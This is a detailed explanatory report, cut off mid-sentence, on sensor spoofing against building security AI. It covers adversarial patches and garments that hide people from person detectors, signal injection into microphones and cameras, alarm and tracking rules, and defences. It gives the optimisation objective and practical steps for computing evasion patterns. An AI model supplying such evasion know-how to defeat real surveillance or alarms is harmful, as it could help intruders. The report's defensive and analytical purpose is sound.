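# Sensor spoofing and environmental manipulation against vision and audio AI in buildings and workplaces

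## How cameras, microphones and building sensors reach a decision

Buildings increasingly rely on trained software to interpret their sensor data. In a school, a program searches camera footage for guns. In an office, another uses radar or a camera to work out whether a room is empty, and the ventilation is adjusted to match. These programs are perception models, which turn sensor data into a judgement such as "person", "empty room" or a transcribed command. Sensor spoofing means making a sensor, or the system behind it, report a plausible but false state of the world. Environmental manipulation means changing what is in front of a correctly working sensor, with a printed pattern, a sign or a sound. Sensors also give wrong readings by accident, and these accidents provide some of the best public evidence of how such errors affect buildings.

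### From a footstep to an alarm

Suppose someone opens the door of a closed office at two in the morning, and a camera, a microphone and a small radar cover the room. Light bounces off the person into the lens, the click of the latch moves the microphone's membrane, and the radar's radio waves come back changed. *SoK*, a 2020 survey of analogue sensor security by Yan, Shin and colleagues, calls each of these physical signals a stimulus and distinguishes it from the measurand, the quantity that somebody wants to know. The distinction matters here because the sensors measure only light, air pressure and radio echoes, and the system has to infer from them that there is an intruder. The camera and the microphone are passive sensors, which take in the signals that reach them, while the radar is an active sensor, which sends out a signal and measures the response.

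Inside each device a transducer converts the stimulus into a weak electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens it, a filter takes out frequencies that the designer counted as noise, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures the result many times a second and records each measurement as a number. Yan and colleagues describe every such component by a transfer function:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the signal that enters the i-th component, nᵢ is the noise that enters at that point, and the output xᵢ₊₁ is the next component's input. Engineers ordinarily treat the noise as an unwanted disturbance. The survey's model of an attack is the same except that a person chooses the noise, at one or more stages, to produce the final number they want. Each component processes its input as if it were valid, so none of them blocks the attack. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust".

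After the converter, the office's system has only numbers. The perception model computes a score from them, say 0.93 for "person", and a decision rule turns the score into an action. The rule may be a simple threshold, or it may also depend on the hour, a second sensor or a person checking the image. NSI (2026), a certification body for security firms, describes a stricter rule for British intruder alarms, in which the monitoring centre contacts the police when it has a confirmed activation. The action is not always an alarm. *A Survey on Sensor-based Threats and Attacks to Smart Devices and Applications*, by Sikder, Petracca and colleagues, gives the examples of a light that turns on when someone is present and a lock that opens when a particular person approaches, so a false detection of a person can let somebody in as well as call a guard.

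A case from Maryland shows that the outcome of an alert also depends on how people handle it after the model raises it. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that examines footage from existing cameras for objects resembling firearms. Alerts above a set threshold go to the company's own monitoring staff, then to school security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a student who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School, with a probability of 90 percent according to a later lawsuit. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28 2025 staff and community update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. The reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06, but the principal reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Armed police handcuffed and searched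 the student (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). The principal had enlarged the image on a phone, and the state's inspector general for education found, according to The Banner, that doing so could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message. The model's accuracy figures would not have revealed the risk that people would act on an alert after it was cancelled.

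### Four places where falsehood can enter

The scene is the easiest point for an intruder to reach. An intruder can carry a printed pattern, hold up a photograph or play a recording, and the sensor will measure it correctly. Yan and colleagues give the example of a hairdryer pointed at a thermocouple, a simple temperature sensor, which then correctly measures the heated air around it but not the temperature of the room. They leave such cases out of their survey because better sensor design cannot prevent them. The defence has to come from elsewhere in the system, such as a test that a face belongs to a living person, or a second sensor.

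An attacker can also falsify a reading through the sensor hardware, without changing the room, by sending a signal into the circuitry by a route the designer never intended. In most of the research, the attacker prepares on an identical device and never touches the target. *SenTrojan* (2026) instead describes a malicious circuit hidden inside the sensor, which makes a previously resistant device respond to a chosen physical trigger. This makes the problem partly one of purchasing, because the sensor is compromised before anyone installs it. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of machines that join computing to physical processes, points out that attacks through the scene and through the hardware require no digital break-in and often look like oddities of the environment. A security team that searches its network logs afterwards may therefore find no trace of the attack.

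Attacks on the data link are more familiar. In one form of data injection, someone who gains access to the cable, the recorder or the network replaces live video of the office with footage from the night before, without going near the camera.

Attackers can also target the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's data or parameters during training, from evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. A backdoor combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training samples, then shows the model the same pattern once it is in use. In a building, an evasion attack usually reaches the model through the scene. A printed pattern on a shirt, for example, enters through the scene and exploits a weakness in the model, so an operator deciding what to fix has to consider both.

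### Signals inside and outside the band

Describing the hardware route requires two more terms, in-band and out-of-band. An in-band signal is one the sensor was designed to measure, such as audible sound for a speech microphone or visible light for an ordinary camera. An out-of-band signal is one the sensor responds to even though it was not designed to measure it. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a label used for many surveys in computer security, sorts out-of-band signals into two types. An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but has the wrong frequency or strength, such as ultrasound at a speech microphone or light so intense that the camera's output sticks at its maximum. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, such as laser light that makes a microphone register sound.

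Such a signal matters only if a chain of energy conversions turns it into a voltage in the circuit. Xiao and colleagues list seven forms of energy, from acoustic to electrical, and arrange the possible conversions in a seven-by-seven table. A vulnerability exists where a path through the table ends in the electrical column. When the laser hits the microphone, light becomes heat, heat causes movement, and movement produces a voltage. Manufacturers rarely look for these paths. Their tests mostly measure accuracy with in-band signals, and the datasheets do not list what else the part responds to. Many of the paths are too inefficient to be useful, so a designer can concentrate on a few.

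An in-band signal can still be fake. A recorded voice played to a microphone is in-band, and so is an imitation echo sent to a radar. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) exclude both from their survey, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, for that reason. A buyer who reads that a product resists out-of-band signals still doesn't know whether it resists either of these attacks.

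### Why a model errs where a person would not

According to NIST, most models that sort inputs into classes learn only a decision boundary. Training adjusts the model until the pictures labelled "person" fall on one side of the boundary and the rest on the other. The model can use any features that separate the two groups, including ones a person would not use, and it is reliable only for inputs that resemble the training pictures. An attacker can deliberately supply one that does not. Because colour and brightness vary continuously, a computer can search for small changes that push the score across the boundary, and those changes may not alter what a person sees. A guard looking at the same picture also knows that someone holding a poster is still a person, but training may not have built that knowledge into the model. The machine-learning methods in wide use have no security proofs comparable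 to those in cryptography, and NIST describes many of the advances in defence as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work.

Xiao and colleagues note that models cope well with noise and partial corruption, and that an attacker who interferes with a sensor will find it hard to get exactly the output he wants because the relation between the raw signal and the model's decision is complex. For example, a recorded command replayed over ultrasound does not easily pass a check of the speaker's identity. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as when Omnilert's staff looked at the Kenwood picture and passed it on.

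### Hiding, inventing and disabling

Research on sensors usually separates spoofing, which produces a false but credible reading, from denial of service, which leaves no usable reading. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots' sensors, calls the latter "jamming". For buildings, spoofing is worth dividing further into hiding a real event and inventing a false one, because the two cause different harms.

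If the intruder in the office succeeds in hiding, the building does not respond, and nobody learns of the failure until later. In other systems, the same error leaves an occupied room without fresh air or a robot moving when it should stop. In January 2025, a student shot another dead at Antioch High School in Nashville. Matthews reports that a lawsuit over the shooting alleges that Omnilert's software was running but failed to identify the handgun beforehand, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection. No court has established this, and nobody alleges that the gunman tried to deceive the software.

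When a sensor reports an event that didn't happen, people lose time responding and may later trust its alarms less. At a Florida middle school, a detector mistook a clarinet for a gun and automatically triggered a lockdown, according to OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025). Fire services in England attended 255,047 false fire alarms in the year to March 2026, according to News on the Block's *Over 56,000 emergency callouts for false alarms in purpose-built flats*. Such alarms made up 43 percent of all incidents in the year to June 2024, according to the official *Fire and rescue incident statistics*. Under the national guidance that Devon and Cornwall Police quote, police stop responding to an intruder alarm after three false calls within a rolling twelve months, and the monitoring centre stops passing on its activations. Enough false alarms can therefore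 have the same effect as hiding a real event from the sensor, because nobody responds when one occurs.

Disabling a sensor is the crudest of the three, and its effect depends almost entirely on the decision rule. An intruder who blinds a camera gains little if the office system treats this as a fault and sends a guard, but stays hidden if the system treats missing data as "no person". Sometimes staff disable the sensor themselves. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train Wi-AI, a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi sensing instead of cameras, but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

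### Knowledge and error measures

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack he has little or no knowledge of the system, though he may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. Researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst adversary, so their results are a poor guide to what a burglar could do. They are a better guide when an attack computed for one model also works on another, because the attacker can then prepare on a public model without examining the building's own. Knowledge of the sensor is separate from knowledge of the model. Xiao and colleagues rate ultrasound attacks on microphones as black-box because nearly all microphones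 share the flaw, while radio-wave interference generally requires tests on the particular device.

Any detector can miss a real event (a missed detection) or raise an alert when nothing has happened (a false alarm). Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. When real events are rare, a larger share of alarms is false than buyers expect. For example, if an office has one intrusion per thousand nights, a detector that catches 95 percent of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet nights will raise about eleven alarms over those thousand nights, and ten of them will be false.

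Published figures often use other denominators. For Baltimore County, Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software had flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it then forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit wrongly infers a false-positive rate above 99 percent from this, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a look. Gunshot-detection microphones in San Jose, California, provide a clearer outdoor example. Northeastern University's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling* reports that, after a recalibration in July 2023, 81 percent of alerts were confirmed gunshots, 7 percent were false and 12 percent remained undetermined. The false share is therefore between 7 and 19 percent. These figures do not measure how many shots the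 microphones missed.

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the intended error occurred, and it means little without the trial conditions. A 90 percent rate may come only from still images taken at one distance under even light. The rate should also be compared with the system's normal error rate. If a camera already misses one person in five in a dim corridor, a pattern that raises this to one in four has little effect. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack, and therefore score each published attack on hardware by its range, the knowledge it requires, and the cost and size of the equipment. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted in 2019 that all openly reported out-of-band attacks had taken place in laboratories.

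### What encryption can secure

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading an office camera's video on its way to the recorder. A digital signature lets the recorder check which device sent the video and whether anyone altered it. If the signature also covers a time stamp, an attacker can't pass off last night's footage as tonight's. These measures protect most of the data link from attackers, and a building should have them.

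Encryption and digital signatures protect a sensor's reading only after it has been converted to a number. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital devices, but that there is no way to authenticate the measurement or the analogue connection that carries it to the converter. Putting the whole chain on one chip with a protected digital output does not solve the problem, because sound at the right pitch has disturbed motion sensors built this way. If a pattern or a stray signal makes an office camera's reading false, the false reading will still arrive intact and with a valid signature. Checking whether the reading is true requires another physical measurement, such as the level of carbon dioxide, which a person in a closed room cannot avoid exhaling.

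## Printed patterns that hide people from cameras

Many security cameras flag an image only when a person detector, a perception model that locates people in an image and draws a box around each one, has found someone. Since 2019, researchers have printed patterns on cardboard and cloth that make these detectors fail to detect whoever is carrying or wearing them. The camera still works normally, and a guard watching the screen can see both the person and the pattern. An adversarial pattern is a visible design computed to make a perception model err, and a patch is an adversarial pattern that covers only part of the scene.

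### How a detector scores candidate boxes

Most of the early experiments attacked YOLOv2, one of a family of detectors that process an image in a single pass. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times smaller in each direction and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). For an image 416 pixels square, it therefore predicts 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes, even if the image shows an empty corridor.

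Each box comes with a position, a size and two kinds of score. The objectness score, o, estimates the probability that the box contains any object at all. The class scores estimate what kind of object it is, and c is the one for "person". A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

s = o × c

The software keeps the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold and discards overlapping duplicates. In the empty corridor, nearly all 845 scores are close to zero. When somebody walks in, a few boxes over the body score highly. An attacker has to bring all of them below the threshold, because one remaining box is enough to trigger an alert.

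A detector is harder to fool than a classifier because it has to find an object at whatever size and place it appears, while a classifier only names the object in a picture that someone has already cropped. Some altered stop signs that fooled classifiers did not fool standard detectors. People are harder for an attacker to hide than stop signs because they differ in build, clothing and posture, while a stop sign is always a red octagon.

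### How the search for a pattern works

The search for an adversarial pattern works like training, except that it adjusts the pattern instead of the network's weights, and it aims to make the detector's answers wrong. Thys and colleagues began with random pixels, pasted them onto photographs of pedestrians and ran the detector. They then calculated how a slight change in each pixel's colour would alter the detector's score, changed all the pixels to lower the score, and repeated the process. The calculation passes backwards through the whole network, so this is a white-box attack.

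A pattern fitted to one photograph would be useless on the next, where the person stands at another angle in other light. The search therefore minimises an average over many photographs and many random changes to the pattern, a technique that goes by the name of expectation over transformation. The following objective puts the terms of Thys and colleagues into the averaging form that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*:

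L(δ) = (1/M) Σᵢ Eₜ[ S(xᵢ, t(δ)) ] + α N(δ) + β V(δ)

The attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimizes L. Each xᵢ is one of M photographs or video frames, and t is a random change to the pattern, such as a tilt, a different size, dimmer light, added noise or, for clothing, a fold. S is the highest person score of any box once the changed pattern is in the picture, and Eₜ is the average over the random changes. Because S is the highest score, the search always tries to lower the score of the box currently most likely to reveal the person.

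N(δ) keeps the colours printable:

N(δ) = Σₚ min |δₚ − k|, with the minimum taken over all printable colours k

The non-printability term measures the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. Without it, the search could settle on a vivid screen colour that prints dull, and the pattern would lose its effect. Xu and colleagues instead printed a palette on a shirt, fitted a formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one, and applied it to every candidate pattern.

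V(δ) keeps the pattern smooth:

V(δ) = Σᵤ,ᵥ √[(δᵤ,ᵥ − δᵤ₊₁,ᵥ)² + (δᵤ,ᵥ − δᵤ,ᵥ₊₁)²]

This term adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. It favours broad, gradual patches of colour over speckle, which helps the attacker because a camera blurs fine speckle away. The factors α and β weight these two terms against the detector's score, and researchers choose them by trial and error.

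An average score can hide a pattern's failures. Suppose a pattern lowers the detector's top score to 0.2 in nine views out of ten but leaves it at 0.9 in the tenth. The mean is 0.27, which is below a threshold of 0.4, but the camera still finds the person in the tenth view. A camera sees someone crossing a lobby from many views, so this pattern could easily fail at least once on the way.

### The cardboard patch and the T-shirt

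Thys and colleagues made a cardboard patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. They tried patterns designed to lower the detector's class score, its objectness score or the product of the two. One pattern that targeted the product resembled a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Lowering objectness alone worked best. With that patch, YOLOv2 found 26 percent of the people it had found without a patch. With a patch of random noise it found 87 percent, so covering part of the body accounts for only a small share of the effect.

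The researchers measured these percentages by digitally pasting patches into photographs. They also filmed a printed version and found that it generally worked, but they judged the footage by eye and gave no rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.

Patterns are harder to design for cloth than for cardboard because cloth creases as the wearer moves. Xu and colleagues filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a chequerboard. They tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame to model how the fabric stretches and folds, and included these distortions among the random changes t. In computer tests, the resulting pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74 percent of frames, compared with 48 percent without the fabric model.

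Printed on a real shirt, the pattern succeeded in 57 percent of frames against YOLOv2 and 47 percent against Faster R-CNN in video of people walking. The 57 percent is an average of 64 percent indoors, 47 percent outdoors, and 59 percent with people and places absent from the training footage. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* gave 63 percent when the work first came out. Xu and colleagues also computed a patch using Thys and colleagues' published code and printed it on the same style of shirt, where it succeeded in 18 percent of frames against YOLOv2. The comparison is fair as a test of shirts, though Thys and colleagues' patch was meant for a rigid board.

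On average, YOLOv2 still found the wearer in about four frames out of ten. These tests used a fairly high detection threshold of 0.7, and a system that accepts less certain detections would presumably have found the wearer in more frames.

### Patterns that cover a whole garment

A single patch stops working when the wearer turns away from the camera. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the patch with a texture that can cover clothes of any shape, so that part of the pattern faces the camera from any angle. They sewed T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth and fooled person detectors with them in physical tests. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou (2025) optimised the pattern over entire sequences of movement instead of separate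 frames. Zhou reports that the printed garments reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors, and that the pattern transferred better between models.

The method has also been used outside the laboratory. The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after police in Berlin installed cameras with behaviour-recognition software at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the reporter held the shirt in front of himself on camera. The box marked "person" vanished, then returned when he took the shirt away. Weckert writes in *Digital Camouflage* (2026) that he trained the pattern with the open-source system of Hu and colleagues and tested it on YOLO detectors. He makes no claim about the Berlin system, which outsiders cannot test,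 and warns that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. The shirt is therefore weak evidence about police cameras, but better evidence that the attack now takes little specialist work, since an artist could make one with free software.

### noRecognition and the wrapped car

In August 2026, TechCrunch's *This 'adversarial' pattern can prevent surveillance cameras from detecting you* (2026) described a much larger search by Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City who calls his project noRecognition. According to a Ukrainian translation of the article, Сизов (2026), *Білл Свірінген винайшов візерунки для свого одягу, що роблять камери спостереження сліпими*, Swearingen ran about 31 million tests in a year and says his patterns can now defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. His program uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves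 by trial and reward. It generates a pattern, checks whether the detectors found what was underneath, and adjusts the next pattern accordingly.

hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research documentation, lists 11 models, of which five detect bodies, four detect faces and two match a face to an identity. One of the body detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. Against that detector, patterns covering the whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 simulated trials, or 61.7 percent. It still found the person in the other trials, so "defeating" a detector doesn't mean escaping it every time. Against YOLOv5, a later relative of the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, the success rate was 90 percent.

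The project's test design is better than in much earlier work. It scores patterns on people who played no part in the search, records from several angles, and repeats each trial with a plain black garment covering the same area. Subtracting the black garment's score removes the effect of merely covering the body. hamradio.my reports the 61.7 percent without a black-garment figure, so it is unclear how much of that the pattern itself achieved.

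All of these numbers are simulated. The first public physical test took place at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, where Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock, a supplier of number-plate readers. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, according to TechSpot. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports weaker results from the Donut Media test. The camera's software identified the bare car as a vehicle with more than 90 percent confidence. The camera still detected the car when its bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

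The 31 million tests measure how extensively the program searched, but the only physical evidence is a test on one car, which barely succeeded. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, likewise calls the results promising but sees significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. The team also left part of the car uncovered. A detector that can still see wheels and windows has plenty of information for recognizing a car, and a person in a patterned sweatshirt still has a visible head, hands and legs.

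### Why results drop outside the test

Distance is the simplest reason a printed pattern stops working. Suppose a camera's view is eight metres wide at the point where a person stands, and the software shrinks the frame to 416 pixels across for the detector. A pattern 40 centimetres wide then occupies about 21 pixels. At twice the distance it occupies about 10, and most of the detail designed to fool the detector is lost. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the T-shirt worked well up to about four metres and within 20 degrees of head-on. It lost much of its effect at 30 degrees, and beyond seven metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

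The shirt also worked less well when the wearer sat down, because sitting hides part of the print. It succeeded in 32 percent of frames, compared with 63 percent when the wearer ran on the spot. A cluttered background, as in many offices, did little to weaken the attack, which had a 73 percent success rate among people and furniture.

A camera also adjusts brightness and colour, reduces noise and compresses the video before the detector receives it. Each make does this differently, and the attacker's simulation may include none of it. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, conclude from the literature that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support strong claims about real use. Hingun (2023), in *REAP*, similarly criticises purely digital tests of road-sign patches for ignoring the sign's position and lighting.

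Patterns can also fail because of how they look when worn. Two Six Technologies' *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap* describes two designs that worked in simulation but failed on a person, because the simulation had not captured how materials wrap, bend and cast shadows. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports that studies of clothing have rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or the way the clothes sat. A pattern that works on a slim wearer may stretch out of shape on a larger one.

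A pattern's success also depends on which detection model the camera runs. In early work, Xu and colleagues tested patterns computed for one of two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, on the other, and the success rate was only 10 to 13 percent. They then computed a pattern against both detectors at once, giving more weight to whichever detector it was fooling less. In computer tests, that pattern reached 53 percent on YOLOv2 and 47 percent on Faster R-CNN, lower than the 74 and 61 percent reached by patterns made for each detector separately. Recent attacks also transfer badly to detectors built on transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other, so a buyer has some reason to prefer such a detector.

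Keeping the model secret offers less protection than these figures suggest, because anyone who buys the same camera may be able to extract its detector, as the noRecognition project did. Some products can be fooled without extracting the detector. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a tester walked past a popular consumer security camera in garments from two small clothing makers, and none of the garments set off the camera's "human detected" alert. A pair of anti-surveillance glasses did not prevent the alert. The trial was informal and used only one camera, but it tested an off-the-shelf product, which most of the academic experiments did not.

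### What remains on the video

The pattern changes the detector's output but doesn't hide the wearer in the video, so a guard who watches it still recognises a person by the face and gait. The pattern also makes the wearer easier for a human to spot than anyone else in the room, just as coloured shapes make a car stand out.

If an office camera records continuously, an intruder who fools the detector will still be on the video, though an investigator who searches the footage with a "person" filter may miss him. A camera that stores images only after a detection may have no image of him. Flock's reader works this way, according to Swearingen's explanation in Carscoops, and saves no photograph when the software's confidence that it sees a vehicle is too low. Continuous recording takes up storage and raises privacy problems, but it preserves evidence that would be lost if recording depended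 on a detection.

### Spotting patterns and retraining detectors

Some defences search the image for a region with suspicious texture, blank it out, and pass the rest to the person detector. This is reasonable against a patterned cardboard square but less effective against a patterned coat, because blanking out the coat also removes most of the person.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) built on the observation that enlarging a patch broke a defence that was supposed to work at any size, and physically tested nine defences against patterned clothes. One set of clothes, with a texture computed against three defended models, had an attack success rate of 96 percent on the undefended detector and at least 65 percent on each of the nine defended ones. The best defence therefore reduced the success rate by about 30 percentage points, and at least six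 of the nine defended models had not been used to compute the texture. The defences worked better when the wearer stood side-on to the camera, which is a modest argument for covering an important doorway from two directions.

A building's security system could instead raise an alert when it detects a suspicious pattern. That avoids the problem of blanking out the coat, but the system would have to tell an adversarial print from a floral dress, and reception staff who see hundreds of visitors a day would soon tire of false alarms.

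Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image. During training, the developer repeatedly generates patterns that fool the current version of the model, labels the pictures correctly, and trains on them. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max over δ of ℓ(θ; x, t(δ)) ]

where ℓ is the size of the detector's error on picture x with pattern δ in it. The inner step finds the worst pattern for the present weights, and the outer step improves the weights against it. In practice the developer can generate only certain kinds of pattern, and the model may remain weak against others. The most robust results so far have come from mixing strong attacks with different aims, which beats training on any single one.

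Swearingen seems to take this defence seriously. Fast Company Middle East reports that he keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking how good those patterns are. His secrecy gives camera buyers a reason to ask how often the supplier retrains the detector and on which attacks, and to give little weight to a single robustness score from the year of purchase.

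Since no model-side defence is close to complete, Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend layering several partial ones: a hardened detector, a check for people who vanish between frames, and a comparison with a thermal camera where there is one. RAND similarly advises combining different sensor types, sampling rates and image resolutions. A plain motion trigger is a cheap addition that responds to any changing pixels, so a patterned shirt does not hide its wearer from it, but a swaying curtain will also set it off. Radar adds a separate measurement that printed colours do not affect.

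### The wearer's case and the operator's

People who make these clothes mostly do so for privacy. Swearingen told Wilmore (2026), in *No Recognition*, "I'm trying to give power back to the people". According to Сизов, he started the project after wanting to attend a protest and feeling uneasy about how many cameras would follow the people there. Weckert objects to automated judgement of behaviour. Software of the kind used in Berlin can report somebody lying on the ground, and he told 404 Media that this could bring the police to homeless people. The clothes also let the public try out AI video surveillance, which authorities seldom open to independent testing. The Mozilla Foundation cites a projection that the market for this technology will grow from 3.9 billion dollars in 2024 to 12.5 billion by 2030.

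This is a good argument for allowing people to wear the shirt, but it gives them little reason to rely on it. A detector that misses a protester in 57 percent of frames still finds them in the other 43 percent, and face recognition may work whatever shirt they wear. Weckert acknowledges this, saying that his shirt is not a tool for evading the police and does not guarantee anonymity.

Such clothing is more useful to an intruder than to a protester. An intruder may need to get past only one camera, at a spot he has chosen, and can leave before anyone arrives if the attempt fails. An average success rate too low for reliable everyday protection can therefore still be far too high for a burglar alarm. An operator whose alarm depends on a person detector alone should assume that someone will eventually walk past it in such a shirt.

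The patterns can also harm the wearer. If a warehouse robot relies on a camera and a person detector to decide when to stop, it may fail to detect an employee who wears a patterned sweatshirt to avoid being monitored. The robot needs a way to stop for obstacles without first recognising them as people. A dress code would not be enough, because the worker's safety would still depend on what somebody chose to wear.

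## Tracking over time and thermal cameras

A person crossing a lobby appears in dozens or hundreds of video frames, and a security system usually combines those frames before it raises an alarm. A shirt that defeats the detector in nine frames out of ten may hide its wearer almost always or almost never, depending on how the software combines the frames. Many sites also use thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light and barely register printed colours.

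### From boxes to tracks

A person detector treats each frame separately. It draws a box around someone in frame 30 and another around the same person in frame 31, but doesn't link the two. A second program, the tracker, joins the boxes into tracks and gives each track an identity number. The system can then count the people in a room, detect that someone has stood in a corridor for ten minutes, or follow a visitor whom a guard has marked. Tracking everyone in view at once is called multi-object tracking.

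For each existing track, most trackers predict where the box will be in the next frame. They commonly use a Kalman filter, a method that estimates position and velocity from the earlier boxes and corrects the estimate whenever a new box arrives. In its simplest form the prediction is

predicted position = last position + velocity × time between frames

The tracker then compares every prediction with every new box. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap, so d = 1 − IoU can be used as a distance. The tracker pairs boxes with tracks so that the total distance is as small as possible. Some trackers add re-identification, in which another network compares each person's appearance with earlier frames.

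Because detectors make mistakes, trackers also need rules for starting and ending a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended settings for video at 30 frames per second. A track starts once the detector has found the object in six consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. It ends after 60 frames without a match, so that a person who walks behind a pillar keeps the same identity.

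An attacker would have to cause 60 misses in a row to erase an existing track. Jia and colleagues calculated that this takes a success rate above 98 percent per frame, which no attack had reached. Even a 98 percent rate would produce 60 straight misses only 30 percent of the time if errors were independent. But this requirement applies only to people the system is already tracking. An intruder who walks in wearing the pattern only has to keep a track from starting.

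### How many detections an alarm needs

Suppose a person is in view for 60 frames, or two seconds, and the detector misses him in each frame with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses him in every frame is 0.9⁶⁰, about 0.2 percent. A system that raises the alarm on a single detection would then almost certainly detect him, but it would also raise the alarm whenever the detector mistakes a coat stand for a person in even one frame.

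Suppose instead that the alarm needs five detections. The person escapes if the number of detections, K, is four or fewer:

P(K ≤ 4) = Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(60, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁶⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.27

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 60. The detector finds him six times on average, so it often finds him fewer than five times. The tracker's filter against false detections can also help the intruder. If the alarm depends on a track that starts only after six detections in a row, he escapes more than 99.9 percent of the time, because the chance that he is detected in all six of any particular six frames is one in a million.

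### Why misses come in runs

In reality the errors are correlated. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, distance, light and folds in the cloth, so a detector that misses a person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. As an extreme case, divide the 60 frames into six stretches of ten and suppose all ten frames in a stretch have the same outcome. The detector then has only six independent chances, and the probability of missing all six is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. A single successful stretch gives ten detections in a row, enough for any of the three rules.

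| Alarm rule | Chance of escape, independent errors | Chance of escape, stretches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 0.2% | 53% |
| Five detections | 27% | 53% |
| Six detections in a row | over 99.9% | 53% |

Correlation raises the first two figures and lowers the third. Real video lies somewhere between the two columns, and a per-frame success rate is not enough to determine where.

Zhou measured the effect in 200 physical video clips. On average, the detector missed people in the printed garments in 86.2 percent of frames, and in 39.6 percent of clips it missed them throughout. If errors were independent between frames, it would miss a person throughout a clip of only 60 frames about 0.01 percent of the time. Part of the gap arises because a garment works well from some camera positions and badly from others, which makes errors within a clip alike. When Zhou optimised the pattern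 on separate frames instead of sequences, the per-frame miss rate fell to 71.3 percent, while the share of clips without any detection fell to 4.2 percent, about a ninth of its earlier value.

Attackers can also aim for long runs of missed detections. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a search that penalises a detection more heavily the longer the run of misses it interrupts. The team tested the printed garments with a commercial surveillance camera, mounted three metres high indoors and five metres high outdoors, at distances of 5 to 30 metres. They report a success rate of 74.8 percent, and the detector's average confidence fell from 84 to 39 percent. Newer detectors were affected unevenly by a pattern computed against the old YOLOv2. In simulation, YOLOv8 detected 64 percent of people and YOLOv12, released in 2025, detected 92 percent. Updating the detector therefore helps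 against existing patterns, though an attacker could compute a new one against the newer model.

### Swapped identities and invented people

An attack on tracking can succeed even when the detector finds everybody. Suppose that Anna and Ben are walking close together. Call their new boxes a and b and their existing tracks A and B. The tracker exchanges their identities if

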